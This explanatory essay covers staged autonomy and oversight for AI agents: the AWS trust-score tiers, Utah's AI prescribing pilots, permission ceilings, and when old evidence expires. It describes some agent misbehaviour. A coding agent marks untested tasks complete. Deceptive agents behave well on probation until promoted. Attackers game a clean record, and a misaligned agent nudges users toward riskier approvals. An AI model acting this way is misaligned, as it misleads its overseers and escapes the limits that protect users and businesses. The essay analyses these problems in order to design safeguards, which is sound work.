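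### Evidence that holds up

Correction rates depend on what a reviewer notices. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, instead ask whether an independent check supports the agent's claim to have finished. They studied 45 sessions between one developer and a programming agent. The agent marked 322 tasks complete after editing code, but 186 of them (58%) had not been tested or otherwise checked since the edit.

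One proposal sets five levels for programming agents, from suggesting code to releasing it unattended, with requirements for each class of task. Before an agent may hand back work without step-by-step approval, each of its claims needs either a check or a visible flag. Before several agents may build on one another's work, checks must support at least 95% of their claims on a reference set of tasks, compared with 42% in the study. An agent loses its level automatically if its results worsen, for example after a model upgrade.

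Their prototype isn't ready to enforce these requirements. It detects whether a check ran after the last edit, but not whether the work passed, so it would accept a failed test as proof. Khan and Kumar K S put fixing this first on their list of improvements. The shop could use the same idea for merges by having a script compare the database before and after each merge.

Evidence can also be sound but no longer relevant. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that tested well under certain market conditions. After a severe market disruption, the agent is the same and its test results are still accurate, but those results no longer justify letting it trade alone. Shajari's system records which assumptions each piece of evidence depends on. When an assumption fails, the system can lower the agent's trading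 limits, require human approval, or restrict the agent to recommendations. The agent can regain authority when new evidence arrives, but never beyond a ceiling the user has set.

The system also handles actions that are already under way. It assigns a new version number whenever the agent's authority changes. If an order approved under version 41 is still in a queue when the limits tighten and version 42 begins, the software at the final step rejects it. Similarly, if the shop held refunds for a day and discovered that fraudsters could trick the agent, it would need to recheck the refunds still waiting as well as tighten the rules for new ones.

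Shajari tested the approach with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, and showed that the rules can work in software. The rules still depend on somebody listing the right assumptions beforehand. For example, a shop that had never considered a product recall wouldn't have set up the system to check for one.

### What 50 actions can show

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a scheme that a company could build with AWS's products. It gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

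| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with a person's approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with unusual actions flagged |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with review only afterwards |

Every new agent starts on probation. To enter a higher tier, it has to score at least five points above that tier's minimum for a whole window. It drops to a lower tier as soon as its score falls below the minimum. The five-point gap keeps small changes in score from moving it back and forth between tiers.

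Safety also has its own minimum score, and an agent that falls below it is demoted whatever its total. The minimum matters because an agent that scored 80 on safety and perfectly on everything else would total 96, just enough for full access.

Neither the total nor the floor can reflect a failure that hasn't happened yet, and 50 actions are too few to reveal rare ones. For a failure rate of p, the chance of a clean window is (1 − p)⁵⁰:

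| Failure rate | Chance that 50 actions show no failure |
|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% |

The scheme would quickly find an error that affects 8% of replies, but would probably miss a failure that happens once in 1,000 actions. Even if each of the three promotions required a new window of 50 actions, that failure would have an 86% chance of not occurring in any of the 150 actions. By the rule of three, 50 clean actions show only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

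A longer window would help, but an agent on probation can only read and list, so even 50,000 clean actions would be weak evidence of how it would write to a database. Before a promotion, the shop should test the agent on the actions the next tier would allow, using a copy of the shop's data. The score also covers the whole agent, not each skill separately.

AWS also blocks a new version from going live if it makes a single unauthorised tool call in tests with simulated attacks. The software plants test cases among real tasks and caps the safety score according to how often staff reject the agent's proposed actions, so a 30% rejection rate limits the score to 70. However, the cap stays at 100 if staff approve everything without reading it.

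Demoting an agent quickly can't reverse its first error, so it won't restore a deleted customer table. If a company runs many copies of an agent and one fails seriously, the company should usually demote all of them, just as California withdrew freeway access from Waymo's whole fleet.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Patients upload photographs of their faces, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the system issues it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, physicians review the prescriptions daily after the system issues them. After that, they review a weekly sample.

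KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, for a total of about 600 in the first two stages. If physicians found no harmful prescriptions among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. With 600 patients, that upper limit falls only to about 0.5%, or one in 200. A harmful error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of not appearing before the weekly samples began.

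A possible rate of one in 200 would be alarming for a dangerous drug but may be acceptable for acne creams. The system can't prescribe oral medication, treat severe acne or invent a treatment. These limits probably protect patients more than the first 600 cases can, because they apply however often the system is wrong. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he would like to extend the program to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in using it for influenza and urinary tract infections. A good record with acne creams in adults would be weak evidence for either extension.

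Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, they would disagree about 24 times in 600 patients. Whether that is a problem depends on how many of those disagreements are over something a physician would consider unsafe, rather than a slightly different cream.

Utah has set numerical requirements for another company, Legion, whose system renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, which they review before the decisions take effect, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly reviews of random samples follow. A fixed pass mark makes it harder to excuse a poor result, but Legion could pass the second stage with nine disagreements, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 1.6%. The agreement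 rate also counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is.

The state gives more weight to severity in overseeing a third company, Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that reviewers assess the risk of each disagreement between the system and a physician. Doctronic must show consistent safety under full review before it can move to review after the prescription.

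Nolla's permission also expires after 12 months under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), and the state does not endorse the technology. An expiry date is a useful safeguard because the permission ends unless somebody decides to extend it.

Utah is also considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that classifies medical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of Nolla's trial meets that definition. The timing matters because a physician who finds a bad prescription the next day can limit the harm but may be too late to prevent it.

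### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

Nolla's system can't earn the right to prescribe oral drugs during its trial, however well it does. Zhang and Zhang argue that every staged scheme needs a permission ceiling like this. When a user grants an agent authority, they fix a set of allowed effects, B. The software can propose new permissions as evidence comes in, but it activates only those that fall within B:

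active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ B

The software can narrow the agent's permissions at any time, but needs evidence to widen them. For instance, the shop might at first let its agent refund up to $20 per order and $100 a day, and set a ceiling of $50 per order and $300 a day. If the agent's record was good, the software could raise the limits to the ceiling, but only the owner could raise them further.

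Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect, such as a payment or a database edit, can fall outside the ceilings the user has issued. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect passes through a monitor.
2. The monitor's description of an action covers everything the action really does.
3. All active permissions, including any the agent passes to other agents, lie within a ceiling the user has issued.
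4. The agent can't control the monitor.

The proof is short. An action's real effects lie within the effects the monitor has checked, those lie within the active permissions, and the active permissions lie within B:

real effects ⊆ checked effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ B

The second assumption may be the hardest to meet. If a tool labelled "correct an address" also redirects open orders, the monitor could approve a call without accounting for the redirect. The theorem also doesn't show that the user would want a given action. An agent could pay $300 in false refunds every day without exceeding the ceiling.

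An agent's record can't replace the ceiling, because the agent helps to produce that record. An attacker who controls the agent could have it complete 50 easy tasks perfectly, earn a promotion, and then misuse its new rights. If good behaviour is all a promotion requires, the shop has to assume that an attacker can reach the top tier, so the shop is only as well protected as that tier's limits allow, whichever tier the agent is in today. AWS's top tier allows full access, but a shop using that scheme could permanently prohibit bulk edits, because prohibitions override permissions in AWS's system.

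A scheme can guarantee a limit below the ceiling only if promotion requires something the agent can't supply, such as an independent audit, a person's signature or a waiting period. The Digital Apprentice meets this condition by requiring human approval, though that offers little protection if the person approves without looking.

With a fixed ceiling, the owner has to decide to raise the limit, so it doesn't rise automatically after the fiftieth good action. The owner can consider things that aren't in the agent's record, such as whether a new backup has cut the cost of the worst error from $100,000 to $4,000. The owner will probably consult the record too, and a clean record can mislead a person as easily as it misleads software. If the owner considers nothing else, the rule merely adds a step.

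Even with a ceiling, permissions tend to widen over time because good evidence accumulates. Zhang and Zhang recommend letting unused rights lapse. If the agent needed a higher refund limit in December, the software could lower it again in January. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but not the maximum damage an attacker could do, since a manipulated agent could earn the right back.

They haven't tested the scheme on real agents. The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose a ceiling that is low enough to offer much protection but high enough not to keep interrupting useful work.

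### When old evidence expires

Zhang and Zhang's scheme also lists the changes that a permission can survive. Any other change suspends the permission, even if the agent's next action is well below the ceiling. They identify six kinds of change that may make old evidence out of date:

- The agent gets a new model, new instructions or new long-term memories.
- It gains a tool or a password, or an existing tool starts to work differently.
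- It begins to pass work to another agent.
- Its task enters a new phase, such as sending replies it previously only drafted.
- Outside material, such as a customer's message, becomes part of its lasting instructions.
- Somebody changes the approval rules, logs or other safeguards.

Some of these changes are easy to miss. An agent that saves notes from its conversations can change every day without an update from its supplier. When a task changes from drafting messages to sending them, mistakes can reach customers even if the agent itself has not changed.

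Model updates also limit how much evidence ordinary work can provide. If the shop gives the agent 1,000 tasks a month and the supplier replaces the model every three months, even a perfect record could never show that the failure rate was below one in 1,000.

In AWS's scheme, changes to the prompt, configuration or tools trigger new tests, but a model update that the supplier doesn't announce might not. Unless the shop resets the score, the new model could also keep the old model's tier until its own actions fill the 50-action window.

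Zhang and Zhang note that suspending a permission after every change would block many harmless changes, which supports IMDA's advice to decide in advance what triggers a review.

### Good behaviour on probation

Probation assumes that an agent will behave much the same after a promotion. But an agent with its own goals might behave well until it gained wider permissions, just as it might behave well if it recognised a test. An attacker could cause the same pattern by planting instructions that take effect only once the agent can pay large refunds.

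Suppose 1,000 agents are on probation. Of these, 900 are reliable, 90 are careless and fail one task in 100, and 10 are deceptive, behaving perfectly until they are promoted and then causing harm. After 500 tasks, all 10 deceptive agents would still have a clean record, but on average fewer than one careless agent would. The chance that an agent with a clean record is deceptive would be about 1.1%, slightly higher than the 1% at the start. Extending probation wouldn't help, because reliable and deceptive agents both behave well during it. The real share of deceptive agents is unknown and may be far smaller.

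*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* raises the related concern that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The paper leaves open how to detect and prevent this.

Checks after promotion can help if the agent can't tell when they will happen. The shop could continue to review a random sample of the agent's work and plant test cases that look like ordinary requests. It could also try to keep the agent from knowing its tier, but this is difficult. For example, AWS's gateway shows an agent only the tools it may be able to use, so a longer list of tools could reveal that it had been promoted.

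The permission ceiling limits the harm even if all these checks fail. With a limit of $300 a day, an agent that began paying false refunds the day after its promotion could cost the shop at most $2,100 before a weekly check of the accounts. If the promotion had also let it merge records, the agent could destroy the customer table on the first day.
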